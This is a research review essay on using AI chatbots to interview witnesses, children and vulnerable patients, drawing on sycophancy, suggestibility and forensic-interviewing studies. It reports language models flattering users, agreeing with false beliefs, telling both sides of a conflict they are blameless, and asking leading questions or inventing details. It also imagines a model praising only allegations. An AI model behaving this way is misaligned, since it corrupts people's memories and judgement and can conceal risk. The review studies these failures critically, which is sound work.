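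Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants, on how this affects people. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a less agreeable one. After eight turns, those who had used the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced that they were right, and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants trusted the sycophantic models more and were more eager to use them again, so developers have little commercial reason to remove the tendency.

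A neutral, machine-like tone made no detectable difference to these effects on people's judgement, and neither did labelling the reply as AI. This weakens the hope, raised by the robot experiments, that people resist suggestions from a machine. Telling a witness "you are talking to an AI" may therefore not protect them. The effect was stronger among people who saw the adviser as objective, which is how many witnesses might see a police chatbot. However, the experiments tested how participants judged their own conduct, not how they remembered events.

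Developers will naturally want an interviewer for frightened children or ill patients to be warm, but training a model to sound warmer can make it less accurate. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* describes a study published in Nature in April 2026. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer and compared them with the originals on more than 400,000 responses. The warm versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical advice and correcting conspiracy claims. They were also about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Versions retrained to sound colder were as accurate as the originals, so retraining alone did not cause the extra errors.

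The accuracy gap widened when users expressed sadness or other emotions, as many victims and patients will. This result is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that varying the style of a reply did not change its influence, because training a model to be warm also changed the content of its replies. The models in the Oxford study could have had the right answers, since the questions concerned matters such as Hitler's death. An interview agent usually has no independent information about what happened to a witness, so it may be even less likely to resist a mistaken guess.

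Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four more recent models through both the apps the public uses and the interfaces developers use to build products. They looked for four behaviours: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's framing of a situation, and siding with the user in a conflict, whichever side the user was on. The table combines all four behaviours.

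| Model tested by Klem and Peters | Sycophancy rate, developer interface | Sycophancy rate, public app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

A police force would probably build its interview agent through the developer interface and add its own instructions. A witness who prepares for court at home, as the complainant in the Lewes trial did, is more likely to use an app, where three of the four models were more sycophantic. ChatGPT's acceptance of the user's framing was 29.9 percentage points higher in the app. Of the four behaviours, accepting the user's framing is the closest to asking a question that treats a witness's guess as fact.

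In the test of taking sides, Klem and Peters gave each model the same conflict twice, once from each person's point of view. DeepSeek told both people that they were not at fault in 82.3% of the conflicts through the developer interface, compared with 43.0% in the app. A police interview agent with this tendency could support both the complainant's account and the suspect's.

These rates do not directly measure the risk of contamination. Some of the behaviour, such as acknowledging that a person is upset, may be appropriate in an interview. The rankings also depend on the test. Klem and Peters cite one benchmark that ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of a group of models and another that ranked it the least. None of these tests used the model as the interviewer, so none measured how often its next question treated as fact something the person had said only might be true.

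### GPT-4 as a witness's assistant

In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied what GPT-4 asks when it helps a witness. They showed 28 people a silent, 36-second security video of a shop robbery. Fifteen minutes later, the participants wrote a witness statement with GPT-4's help. Thirteen used the ordinary model, and 15 used a version guided by a standard protocol for questioning eyewitnesses. The protocol version was supposed to build on what the witness had already written. If the witness mentioned a vehicle, for example, it could ask what colour the vehicle was, but not whether it was red.

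Without being instructed to mislead, the ordinary model asked one participant whether an accomplice had been acting as a lookout. The participant was grateful for the question because it raised something they had not considered. When another participant asked for help recalling details, the model replied that robbers typically wear masks or hoodies. It also described sounds in the silent video. Participants noticed such obvious errors but were less sure about plausible ones, such as the number of people or the colour of their clothes. They tended to blame this uncertainty on their own poor memory.

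An hour after writing their statements, the participants answered 50 factual questions about the video. The two groups scored almost the same, averaging 24.23 with the ordinary model and 24.20 with the protocol version. In groups this small, the true difference could be about three questions in either direction. The study also had no group without GPT-4, so the result does not show that either version was harmless.

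Users of the ordinary model judged the intruder more harshly, with an average of 8.15 against 10.00 on a scale from 3 to 21 (P = 0.043). But Zhou and colleagues compared the groups on four measures of opinion, and four independent tests would produce at least one P value below 0.05 by chance about 19% of the time.

The protocol may have helped people judge their own memory. Among those who used it, people who felt they understood the event clearly tended to score better on the facts (a correlation of 0.55). In the other group, this feeling correlated with trust in GPT-4's output (0.66) but not with accuracy. The groups had only 13 and 15 people, so these patterns need to be tested in a larger study.

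Even the protocol version could confirm an account by accident. One of its users felt reassured because "it didn't say I was wrong after I said it". A neutral interviewer may therefore need to tell witnesses at the start that it does not know what happened and cannot correct them.

Zhou and colleagues did not count leading questions in either group. Their examples show that GPT-4 asks them without being told to, but not how often it does so or how much the protocol reduced them.

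### What AI interviewers did in 2026

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, gave a model little guidance to observe its default behaviour. A voice version of GPT-4o interviewed 15 university students about their use of AI, following an outline and a short prompt. The researchers classified all 428 of its turns. Only 4.9% asked for more detail about an earlier answer, while 27.1% merely acknowledged what the student had said. Of the turns that contained a question, 28.7% contained at least two, although the prompt told the model to ask one at a time. Avoiding leading questions takes more judgement than asking one question at a time, so a prompt alone may not prevent them.

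GPT-4o also evaluated the students' answers. It sometimes praised the contribution, which can encourage a person to continue, and sometimes endorsed the content, which gives them an opinion. One student said consulting firms were starting to use AI a little and might use it to train staff. GPT-4o called these great examples and added that AI could speed up learning and improve accuracy. It then asked about the possible downsides of "that reliance on AI", although the student had not said firms relied on it.

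In a single turn, the model confirmed an answer, elaborated on it and based the next question on this stronger version, much like the chatbot in the example of the patient's fall. When the student then described several downsides, GPT-4o agreed with those too. Zhang and colleagues did not count how often the model endorsed answers, and they had no human interviewer to compare it with.

Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, did make that comparison. They randomly assigned 41 students to a text interview with either a small language model or one of two people with some interviewing experience. The model and the human interviewers had the same guidelines, which included avoiding leading questions and not judging. The researchers rated the answers for relevance and detail, but did not count how often the model or the human interviewers broke the guidelines.

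The AI asked an average of 31 questions per interview, and the human interviewers asked 14. If the same share of their questions were leading, the AI's interviewees would face more than twice as many leading questions. Five of the AI's interviewees used a button to skip questions, 22 times in all, while nobody skipped a question from a person. People may find it easier to refuse a machine, which would give them some protection against pressure. They may also have tired of the AI's repeated follow-ups.

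A screenshot published by Guven and colleagues shows how easily a follow-up question can presuppose things the respondent didn't say. Someone writes that they think they were about 20 when they first thought about the green transition. They are then asked what specific event or experience at the age of 20 led to this. The question treats the estimated age as a fact and presupposes that there was such an event or experience. The caption does not identify the interviewer, and a person could easily have written the same question.

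The study of psychiatric intake sessions came closer to a direct comparison. It counted unprompted guesses by both a model and clinicians, and the model made more. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counted leading questions in interviews with 450 people, but compared AI interviewers only with one another.

Interviewees' ratings are a poor substitute for such counts. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents rated an AI interviewer as polite, clear and impartial. But people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted a model more when it took their side, so interviewees may rate an interviewer as impartial partly because it agreed with them.

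## Do the findings hold for children and other vulnerable people?

Much of the concern about AI interviewers involves frightened children and confused patients, but most of the evidence comes from adult volunteers who had watched a short film. The robbery experiment and the studies of the Minhas chatbot, ChatCharlie and the GPT-4 statement assistant all used adults. Vulnerable people may accept suggestions more readily from any interviewer, and research with human interviewers gives some idea of how much more. They may also see a machine differently than other people do, but there is less evidence on that, and it is harder to interpret.

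### Young children

Young children have trouble keeping track of where a detail came from, and they are used to adults knowing more than they do. Both problems lessen quickly with age. In the play-session study by Lee and Shin, seven- and eight-year-olds were much less suggestible than five- and six-year-olds, and scored 0.43 for free recall, compared with 0.17 for the younger group. Results from the children aged six to eight whom ChatGPT questioned may therefore be a poor guide to how a four-year-old would respond.

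Interviewers try to offset children's deference with ground rules, such as telling them to speak up when the interviewer gets something wrong. *Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules* describes earlier research in which four- and five-year-olds struggled with that instruction. By about seven, most children understood several of the rules, but 39% of the eight- and nine-year-olds still failed at least one. A chatbot can open every interview with "Tell me if I make a mistake", but the youngest children may not act on it, so their protection has to come from what the chatbot asks and how it reacts.

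### Praise and false allegations

The best evidence on how jurors react to suggestive interviewing comes from the McMartin Preschool case in California. Prosecutors charged staff there with sexually abusing children in the 1980s but won no convictions. Wood and Garven (2000) note in *How Sexual Abuse Interviews Go Astray* that jurors said afterwards that suggestive interviewing had undermined the children's credibility.

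*More than suggestion* (Garven, Wood and colleagues, 1998) tested interviewing techniques from the McMartin transcripts on preschool children who had met a visitor in their classroom. The 36 children interviewed with these techniques made false accusations against the visitor 58% of the time, compared with 17% for the 30 children who were asked only suggestive questions. Something other than the suggestive questions therefore caused most of the false accusations in the first group, but the McMartin interviewers had used several kinds of pressure at once, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

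In *The Effects of Reinforcement on Children's Mundane and Fantastic Claims* (2000), the same team tested some of these techniques separately on 120 children aged five to seven. One was reinforcement, meaning reward and punishment, such as praising a child for an allegation or treating a denial as a poor answer. Children who received it made false allegations against a classroom visitor 35% of the time, compared with 12% for the controls. When asked about fantastic events, such as being taken from school in a helicopter, children made false allegations 52% of the time with reinforcement and 5% without it.

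Poor memory is unlikely to explain the children's false claims about flying in a helicopter. A five-year-old who has never flown in one can reject the claim without working out where the idea came from, and the controls almost always did. The children had more likely learned which answers the interviewer wanted. They repeated their allegations in a second interview, even though they were no longer rewarded for them. They may have come to believe the allegations, or may only have wanted to be consistent.

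### How close the parallel with chatbots is

These experiments are the closest human parallel to an agreeable chatbot because the harm came from what the interviewer said after an answer. The line-up studies also isolated the effect of praise, but they measured adults' certainty about a choice they had already made, while Garven and colleagues measured whether children would accuse an innocent person. Some stock chatbot phrases also come close to techniques that Wood and Garven classify as improper, such as implying that a child can show how helpful or clever they are by making an allegation. "That's really helpful, well done" could imply this if it follows an accusation.

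Unlike the reinforcing interviewers, who rewarded one kind of answer, a model that simply agreed with everyone would praise one child for saying that the visitor tore a book and the next for saying that he did not. Such praise does not favor either answer, although it may still make a child more confident in a guess. General friendliness may even help, since Wood and Garven cite research in which children gave more accurate statements to warm, supportive interviewers.

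Approval is therefore a problem when it depends on the answer. A language model could begin to do this without being instructed to. If its case summary names the father, it might call a child brave for saying that he hurt her, but respond to "no" by rephrasing the question. Wood and Garven also count repeating a question as reinforcement if the repetition suggests that the first answer was wrong. To notice the bias, someone would have to compare the model's replies to "yes" with its replies to "no".

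Wood and Garven also distinguish improper interviewing, which can produce false allegations, from clumsy interviewing, which usually produces only a thin and unconvincing account. An interviewer who uses long words, interrupts or asks too many closed questions may be clumsy without being improper. Much of what GPT-4 did wrong with the child avatars, such as chatting about penguins, was clumsy. Wood and Garven report, from their experience as trainers and not from an experiment, that less than two hours of training and light supervision largely eliminated improper techniques, but that clumsiness was much harder to correct. If this also holds for machines, developers may find it easier to stop a model from praising allegations than to make it a good interviewer of children.

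### Yes-saying and intellectual disability

In the early 1980s, Carol Sigelman and her colleagues found that people with intellectual disabilities had a strong tendency to say yes when in doubt. They gave suitable answers to yes-or-no questions more often than to either-or questions, and had most trouble with verbal multiple-choice and open-ended ones. An interviewer who wants some answer will therefore tend to ask yes-or-no questions, even though acquiescence makes those answers the least trustworthy.

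Brown, Lewis and Lamb (2015), in *Preserving the Past*, could check whether children's answers were true, not just suitable, because they staged the event themselves. It was a first-aid and safety lesson lasting about an hour, during which two adults argued over equipment. They compared children aged 7 to 12 with mild or moderate intellectual disabilities, children of the same age without disabilities, and younger children of the same mental age. Trained interviewers used a version of the NICHD protocol and left the suggestive questions until the end.

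Children with moderate disabilities answered 37% of the suggestive questions accurately, compared with 49% for those with mild disabilities and 59% for children of the same age without disabilities. A younger comparison group scored 50%, close to the score of the children with mild disabilities. Developmental level therefore seems to account for the suggestibility of children with mild disabilities, but those with moderate disabilities did worse than their mental age would predict.

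The differences in accuracy between the groups almost disappeared when the interviewers used open invitations. Depending on the group, 88% to 95% of what the children said in reply was correct, compared with 50% to 63% for option-posing questions. A child with a moderate disability can therefore be a very accurate witness if the interviewer uses open invitations.

Children with moderate disabilities reported about 44 details in all, half as many as others of their age, and only about 15% of those details came in reply to open invitations. Direct questions, such as "Which plaster did you choose?", produced many more. An interview agent that used only open invitations would avoid leading these children but would miss much of what they know.

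Giving an early account, an opportunity ChatCharlie's designers offer adult witnesses, also helped the children. Some were interviewed a week after the lesson and again six months later, while others had only the later interview. Those with an early interview were more accurate at six months and, on the whole, more resistant to suggestion. The group with moderate disabilities showed no gain in resistance (36% with an early interview, 38% without), but it was the smallest group. Brown and colleagues excluded children with autism, Down's syndrome or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, so the figures may not apply to many of the people with disabilities whom police interview.

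Some researchers who analysed quality-of-life interviews in the 1990s disputed that acquiescence is a trait of disabled people, arguing that it is probably a product of interviews that run like tests. If an interviewer needs an answer that fits a form and keeps rephrasing the question until they get one, the interviewee may reasonably conclude that the first answer was wrong. On this view, a chatbot that must fill every field in a record would recreate the same conditions, and its patience would be no advantage if it kept rephrasing the question.

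A diagnosis is only a rough guide to who is suggestible. *Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls* (Gudjonsson, Giostra and Vagni, 2026) compared 95 children with dyslexia and 109 without on the Gudjonsson scale. Poor verbal recall and difficulty in spotting absurd details explained much of the link between dyslexia and suggestibility. Children with the same diagnosis may differ widely in both, so an interviewer would learn more from how well a child recalls a practice event than from the diagnosis.

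### Dementia, trauma and severe mental illness

For people with dementia, the main risk is source confusion. Wylie and colleagues' meta-analysis found that older adults accept more misinformation than young ones, but dementia differs from normal ageing. A man with Alzheimer's disease may forget a conversation within the hour but still find a name from it familiar, and he may then attach that name to a theft he is trying to describe. He could also forget the suggestion altogether, in which case he cannot carry it into the next interview. Studies of healthy older adults cannot show which effect is stronger. A chatbot that quotes a person's earlier answers back to them would make source confusion more likely.

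A trauma survivor may remember an event accurately and still agree to something false because agreeing ends the interview sooner. Suggestion can also distort memories of stressful events, as it did for the soldiers who accepted false details about their own harsh interrogation. In the Oxford experiments, models that researchers had trained to sound warm lost more accuracy when users expressed sadness, so a distressed witness could face a less reliable interviewer when she is least able to contradict it. However, if survivors find a machine easier to refuse, as the students whom Guven and colleagues studied may have, they may feel less need to give a false answer to end the interview.

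Psychosis can make it hard to tell what one has imagined from what one has perceived, and a sycophantic model would make that worse. Suppose a patient says that his neighbours may be listening through the wall. If the model asks how long they have been listening, it treats his suspicion as fact. A psychiatrist would instead ask what he had noticed and how he understood it. In severe depression, errors may lean more predictably towards self-blame, since a person who already blames herself may accept any suggestion that she was at fault. She may also lack the energy to argue, and her short answers could prompt a model to ask leading questions.

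These mechanisms are plausible, but they do not establish how large the effect is. The robbery experiment's 9.6-point difference cannot simply be scaled up for a patient with dementia or psychosis.

### Whether people defer to machines

Vulnerable people could comply either less or more with a machine interviewer than with a human one. A child may comply less because they feel less pressure to please a machine than to please an adult, or comply more because they think the machine knows everything.

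In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) tested social pressure with a task devised by the psychologist Solomon Asch. Participants say aloud which of three lines matches another line. The answer is obvious, but on 12 of the 18 trials the rest of the group all give the same wrong answer before the participant speaks. Vollmer and colleagues assigned 60 adults to do the task alone, with three other people or with three small humanoid robots. Adults tested with other people were much less accurate on those 12 trials than adults tested alone, and 83% of their wrong answers matched the group's. The robots had no detectable effect.

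Children reacted differently. Among 43 children aged seven to nine, those who sat with the robots did worse than those who worked alone on the 12 trials where the robots were wrong, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'. They did no worse on the six trials where the robots were right, so distraction alone cannot explain the errors. Bethel and colleagues found that a robot's misleading questions had no detectable effect on witnesses, but these results are a reason not to extend that finding to children without further evidence.

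The study by Vollmer and colleagues does not show that children defer to robots more than to people, because no group of children did the task with human companions. The researchers left out this group because it is hard to get several children to play along convincingly. Mother Jones' *Kids Are Especially Tough to Interview About Abuse. Are Robots the Solution?* (2020) describes an experiment, also from Bethel's research, in which children watched a slideshow of a crime and then received false information from either a person or a robot. The robot misled them less. The two findings are consistent if robots sway children, but less than adults do.

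Other results point towards greater deference. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) cites an experiment by Stower, Kappas and Sommer in which children trusted a robot over a human when they had to choose between them. In *Robot-Mediated Interviews*, 21 children aged seven to nine talked about a recent school event with an adult and with the robot KASPAR, and behaved very similarly with both. That study did not test suggestion, but it gives no sign that children feel free to ignore a robot interviewer's questions.

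Small robots are also a poor stand-in for a fluent chatbot. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), 115 young people aged 8 to 18 built 119 chatbots and explained what made them trustworthy. Those aged 10 to 13 made their chatbots more confident than those aged 14 to 18 did. Some children deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy because they worked as intended. Older students linked trust to openness and to confidence that matched the chatbot's knowledge.

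A ten-year-old who says "I trust it" may mean that the chatbot works, not that it tells the truth, so researchers cannot use such answers to predict whether the child will accept a false detail. The children's preference for confident chatbots is more worrying, because a confident tone is easy to produce and does not indicate accuracy. But the children were designing chatbots, not answering a chatbot's questions about a crime.

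Neither prediction holds for everyone. Adults in these experiments resisted small robots, while people who talked to GPT-4 about the robbery accepted more false details than those who answered scripted questions. Who owns the machine may matter as much as what kind of machine it is. Vollmer and colleagues suggest that the children may have conformed because an adult experimenter had given the robots authority, and add that a robot could act as a proxy for its owner. A chatbot that displays a police badge would likewise carry the authority of the police, whom many children and disabled adults already find hard to contradict.

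### Language models that have interviewed children

Direct evidence is strongest for children of primary-school age. *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* adds two later experiments to the study by Sun and colleagues. HEUNI, a United Nations-affiliated crime-prevention institute in Helsinki, announced the paper in February 2026 (*Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing*, 2026). In the first experiment, either a language model or a person supplied the questions for the rapport-building phase, and all the children then answered the same standard questions about a mock event.

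Children talked more, gave fuller answers and later recalled the event more accurately when the model had built the rapport. They liked both interviewers equally. This is good evidence that building rapport through a model need not make a child's account less accurate. But the memory questions were fixed, so the model could not lead the children about the event or build on a guess. The result supports letting a model handle the opening conversation, but it doesn't show what happens when the model also takes over the questions about the event.

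In *Applying LLM-Powered Virtual Humans to Child Interviews in Child-Centered Design*, Li and Cai (2025) argue that a human interviewer's tone and body language can lead children to give answers that please the interviewer. They argue that a virtual human, an animated character with a face, a voice and gestures, can keep its questions consistent and neutral when it runs on a language model. In support, they describe a GPT-4 prompt with neutrally worded base questions and automatic checks for bias.

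Their experiment did not test that claim. Fifteen children aged 6 to 12 talked to the system about subjects such as hobbies and school, while human experts monitored the interviews and stepped in when needed to keep them unbiased. Li and Cai measured how long the interviews lasted, how many words the children said and how they rated the experience on a scale of smiley faces. They did not count leading questions, compare the system with a human interviewer or check whether any answer was true.

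The researchers compared three ways of dividing the work between people and the AI, and the version with the most human guidance did best. Children rated it 4.67 out of 5, compared with 3.33 for the most automated version, and spoke 129 words on average rather than 100. But its interviews lasted longer, at 13.9 minutes compared with 10.4. If the word counts are totals for the whole interview, the children spoke between nine and ten words a minute in both versions.

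Li and Cai's design includes some of the cues they blame human interviewers for giving. One set of gestures, meant to encourage, combines a smile with a nod or a thumbs-up. If the character made these gestures after only some answers, it would be rewarding those answers much as the McMartin interviewers did. Li and Cai also recommend large eyes, a round face and a warm voice because these make children trust a character more, but a child who trusts the interviewer may be less willing to correct it.

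The table shows how far the experiments above have tested language-model interviewers with each group, using events whose details the researchers knew.

| Group | Tests with a language-model interviewer | What they leave unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged six to eight | Sun and colleagues tested ChatGPT's questions on 40 children | How often the model led them, and whether its reactions changed their accounts |
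| Children under six | GPT-4 questioned simulated children, but no real ones | Whether real children would resist its suggestions |
| People with intellectual disabilities | None | Acquiescence to a machine, and whether its rephrasing changes answers |
| People with dementia | None | Whether suggested details outlast the conversation |
| Trauma survivors | None | Whether distress makes the person, the model or both more agreeable |
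| People with psychosis or severe depression | None | Whether the model's agreement strengthens delusions or self-blame |

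## Does avoiding suggestion mean that fewer people disclose?

Most experiments on suggestion count false reports. They cannot show how many true reports cautious questioning misses, because participants, such as students who have watched a film of a robbery, have no reason to hide what they saw. Abused children and suicidal patients often have reasons to hide abuse or suicidal thoughts. Forensic interviewers mainly fear that a question will produce a false accusation, while clinicians and child-protection workers also fear that someone who does not disclose will remain in danger.

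There are grounds for worrying about both false allegations and silence. O'Donohue et al. (2018), in *The Frequency of False Allegations of Child Sexual Abuse*, conclude that the vast majority of allegations are true, but that false ones occur often enough to matter. It is harder to measure how many abused children stay silent. *Trends in children's disclosure of abuse in Israel* (2016) covers 26,446 children whom investigators interviewed about suspected abuse between 1998 and 2002. Of these, 65% made an allegation, but only 50% of those aged three to six did, and children of all ages were less likely to make one when the suspect was a parent. Some who made no allegation were probably protecting a parent, although suspicions about parents may also be wrong more often.

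### Why an open prompt can miss abuse

Many children say nothing because they are scared or embarrassed, or expect that nobody will believe them. Lamb (2019), in *Timely disclosures mean timely interventions for young offenders and victims*, adds that they are especially reluctant to describe abuse by relatives and others they depend on. An open prompt lets a reluctant child talk about something else.

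Other victims do not see what happened to them as abuse. One forensic interviewer told Morlat and Alison about teenage girls who believe they are in a romantic relationship with an adult man. When the interviewer asks whether anything made them uncomfortable or seemed wrong to them, they sincerely say no. A more direct question also fails if it relies on the girl's own judgement of the relationship.

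*Children's Memories of a Physical Examination Involving Genital Touch* (Saywitz, Goodman and colleagues, 1991) shows how much an open prompt can miss. The researchers arranged medical check-ups for 72 girls aged five and seven. Half the girls had a routine external genital examination as part of the check-up, and the other half had their spines checked instead. A week or a month later, an interviewer asked each girl to tell everything she could remember.

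Only 8 of the 36 girls who had the genital examination (22%) mentioned it. When the interviewer pointed to the place on a doll and asked whether the doctor had touched them there, 31 of the 36 (86%) said yes. So most of the girls had remembered the touch but left it out. The seven-year-olds in this group also recalled less about the whole visit than seven-year-olds who had the spinal check. Saywitz and her colleagues suspect the reason was embarrassment, which grows at about that age.

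The direct question produced few false reports. No girl in the spinal group mentioned genital touch in her free account, and only 1 of 35 wrongly said yes when asked directly. With so few girls, the true rate could be as high as 15%. About 22% of the girls who had not had the spinal check wrongly said they had, so embarrassment may have held down false reports of genital touch as well as true ones. Unlike the children in the Sam Stone study, the girls had heard no rumours about the doctor and had only one interview.

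Protocols for interviewing children allow direct questions only as a later step. Under the NICHD protocol, the interviewer first asks why the child has come to talk. If the child does not say, the interviewer can mention something already known, such as a conversation with a teacher. The interviewer must do this before asking whether somebody did what investigators suspect, and the question must not name the suspect.

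Researchers do not know how many children need that last step. The preschool interviews in *And Then He Hit Me* cannot be used to estimate the number, because the interviewers offered few invitations and every child in the sample disclosed. *Meta-analysis of the effects of two interviewing practices on children's disclosures* (Lavoie, Wyman and colleagues, 2021) found that open questions drew fuller descriptions of sensitive events than closed questions did, by about half a standard deviation. This does not show that open questions lead more children to disclose in the first place, and Lavoie and colleagues cite research in which victims of sex trafficking used open questions to evade the subject.

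### Support without confirmation

Interviewers can also help people speak by supporting them without confirming what they say. "Take your time" is suitable whether or not a child has something to report. An interviewer who says "That must have hurt" treats the event as real and introduces pain the child may not have mentioned. If the child has already said it hurt, the interviewer can acknowledge this and ask to hear more.

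The revised NICHD protocol is built on this distinction. Lamb, who helped to develop it, lists six kinds of support:

- using the child's name
- thanking the child for listening or for giving a lot of detail
- showing interest in the child
- expressing concern for the child's welfare
- responding to feelings that the child has expressed
- encouraging the child to report

He also describes an error called suggestive support, in which the interviewer assumes something about the child's situation or praises the child only for saying certain things.

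Two of the approved kinds come close to that error. Thanking children for giving many details rewards those who tell a long story more than those who say nothing happened. *Expert interviewers' approach to navigating forensic interviews with adolescents* gives "It's really important that you tell me if something happened to you" as an example of encouragement. The "if" leaves room for a denial, but a child who hears the sentence again after each denial may decide the interviewer wants a different answer.

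Children seem to be less suggestible when the interviewer is supportive regardless of what they answer. *Effects of Interviewer Support on Children's Memory and Suggestibility* (Saywitz, Wells and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 15 studies of children aged 3 to 14. In all but one of the experiments that used misleading questions, children resisted those questions better when the interviewer was supportive. They also made slightly fewer errors on ordinary questions. Children may find a friendly adult easier to contradict. But the unsupportive interviewers in many of these experiments were stern, spoke in a monotone and avoided eye contact, so part of the difference may come from the effects of a cold interviewer rather than the benefits of a supportive one.

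In most of the experiments, interviewers gave support at random or at set points, so it could not reward particular answers. Software could follow such a schedule more strictly than a person. Training a model to sound warm is a poor substitute because the warm models in the Oxford study agreed more often with false beliefs.

### The trials of the revised NICHD protocol

The most informative trial, *Allegation rates in forensic child abuse investigations* (2014), compared the standard protocol with an early version of the revised one in interviews with 426 children aged 4 to 13, all suspected victims of abuse within the family. Children were significantly more likely to make allegations under the revised protocol. Independent evidence had confirmed the abuse in these cases, so the extra allegations were true. The trial could not show whether support also produces false allegations, because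 it included no children who had not been abused.

Israel then made the revised protocol compulsory and gave its interviewers about a year of training. Supervisors reviewed each interviewer's recent work in individual sessions, using counts of supportive remarks, inadequate remarks and missed opportunities. Lamb reports that interviewers became more supportive and made fewer inadequate remarks, while their use of invitations did not change. In a separate comparison of 88 standard and 166 revised interviews, interviewers using the revised protocol asked more open questions and fewer closed ones about the alleged abuse, so the added support had not made their questions more leading.

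The effect on disclosure across the country was small. Among 14,874 children interviewed between 2014 and 2016, 70.6% made an allegation under the standard protocol and 73.2% under the revised one, or about 235 extra allegations among the 9,037 children who had the revised interview. Palo Alto University's *Increasing emotional support and rapport building in forensic interviews* reports that the odds of an allegation were 14.3% higher under the revised protocol, after adjustment for age, type of abuse and relationship to the suspect.

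Nobody knows how many of the extra allegations were true. The study compared two periods, so other changes in Israel could have contributed to the increase. Interviewers also judged more statements credible under the revised protocol, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because professionals are poor at judging which children are reporting accurately. A supportive interview may make a child more truthful, or only more expressive and therefore more convincing.

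Palo Alto University's *The effects of familiarity and support on children's disclosure of transgressions* summarises a laboratory experiment in which supportive interviewers, using open questions, got more complete and consistent reports of an adult's wrongdoing than neutral interviewers did. Lavoie and colleagues pooled nine studies, nearly all of real investigations, and found that rapport and support were associated with more disclosure, by 0.55 standard deviations. Some of that association may arise because a child's reluctance reduces the interviewer's support. According to the review by Saywitz and Wells, interviewers tend to offer less support and ask more closed questions when a child is reluctant, perhaps out of frustration. An AI interviewer that gave support on a fixed schedule would at least avoid that reaction.

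### Questions about suicide that invite a "no"

In suicide-risk interviews, a leading question can stop patients from reporting suicidal thoughts they do have. McCabe, Sterno and colleagues (2017), in *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*, examined recordings of 319 psychiatric appointments in the United Kingdom. Psychiatrists asked about suicidal thoughts 83 times, always with a yes-or-no question. Sixty-two of these questions (75%) invited a "no", such as "You don't have thoughts of harming yourself?" The other 21 invited a "yes", such as one that asked whether the patient became suicidal.

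Patients answered "no" to 66% of the questions that invited a "no" and to 43% of the others. After a "no", the psychiatrist usually moved on to another subject. More than half of the psychiatrists used only negative wording, which looks like habit, and psychiatrists were not reliably more likely to use positive wording with patients whose symptom ratings showed more suicidal thoughts. Both findings count against the possibility that the difference arose because psychiatrists saved negative wording for patients who seemed well. McCabe and Sterno's team also cite a randomised trial in which doctors uncovered more of their patients' concerns when they asked about "some" other concerns than when they asked about "any".

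A later study found a larger gap among patients who had come to an English emergency department with suicidal thoughts or after harming themselves. McCabe, Bergen and colleagues (2023), in *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments*, analysed 46 recorded assessments. Patients disclosed thoughts or plans of self-harm after 8% of the closed questions that invited a "no" (2 of 26) and 65% of those that invited a "yes" (12 of 20). The clinicians chose their own words, and their questions ranged from current thoughts to future safety, so wording may not account for the whole gap.

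Patients could also tell from some of the questions what would follow from their answer. When a clinician asks "If you went home now, would you do anything to harm yourself?", the patient may have waited for hours and want to leave. Patients often struggled to predict their own behaviour, and one said he would like to say no but could not guarantee it. Another patient was asked about her feelings at that moment, and she readily confirmed that she was scared she might hurt herself.

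Clinicians sometimes avoid asking about suicide because they believe the question can put the idea into a patient's head. Madelyn Gould of Columbia University and her colleagues tested this belief in a randomised trial of 2,342 high-school students in New York State, published in 2005. Half of the students answered questions about suicide in a first survey. These students were no more distressed afterwards than the others, and no more likely to report suicidal thoughts two days later. This is good evidence that the question itself does little harm. But the trial did not test a chatbot that asks the question and then agrees with the patient that life is hopeless.

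### Direct questions in an AI intake interview

A question can name the subject directly without leading the patient. "What thoughts have you had about ending your life?" is direct and open, but assumes the patient has had some. "How do you feel about the future?" assumes less, though a patient can answer it without mentioning suicide. McCabe and Sterno's team argue that no yes-or-no question is completely neutral, because its grammar always favours one answer. An interviewer can still reduce the pressure by asking how often a thought has occurred and including "not at all" among the answers. The PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, does this. *Recognising and Responding to Suicide-Risk Factors in Primary Care* reports that the PHQ-9's question about being better off dead or hurting oneself reliably identifies people with suicidal thoughts.

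Doctors tend to word questions so that the patient can confirm that all is well. A language model could easily pick up this habit from their conversations, or from being trained to be reassuring. It might ask "You're not having any thoughts of harming yourself, are you?", receive a "no", and praise the patient for coping well. The model's sycophancy would then help conceal any risk, even though the model added no false details.

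The structure of an intake form can have a similar effect. Patients answered 19 of the psychiatrists' 83 questions with a story instead of a yes or no, usually because their feelings were mixed, and the psychiatrists then tended to press for a yes or no. A form with a compulsory yes-or-no field would force every such patient to choose. In the emergency department, open questions brought out these mixed feelings.

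### Whether people tell machines more

People may tell a machine things they would be ashamed to tell a person. In 2014 Gale Lucas and her colleagues at the University of Southern California had adults talk to a virtual interviewer, an animated figure on a screen, and told some of them that a computer ran it and others that a person did. Those who believed a computer ran it reported less fear of disclosing and showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. The belief that nobody was operating the interviewer seems to have mattered more than its appearance.

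But shame is only one reason people stay silent. Patients also fear that an honest answer will lead to a hospital admission or the loss of their children, and a child may fear what will happen to a parent. If the chatbot passes its notes to the same psychiatrist or social worker, the same things could still happen. More people might disclose if the chatbot hid this from them, but that would be deceptive.

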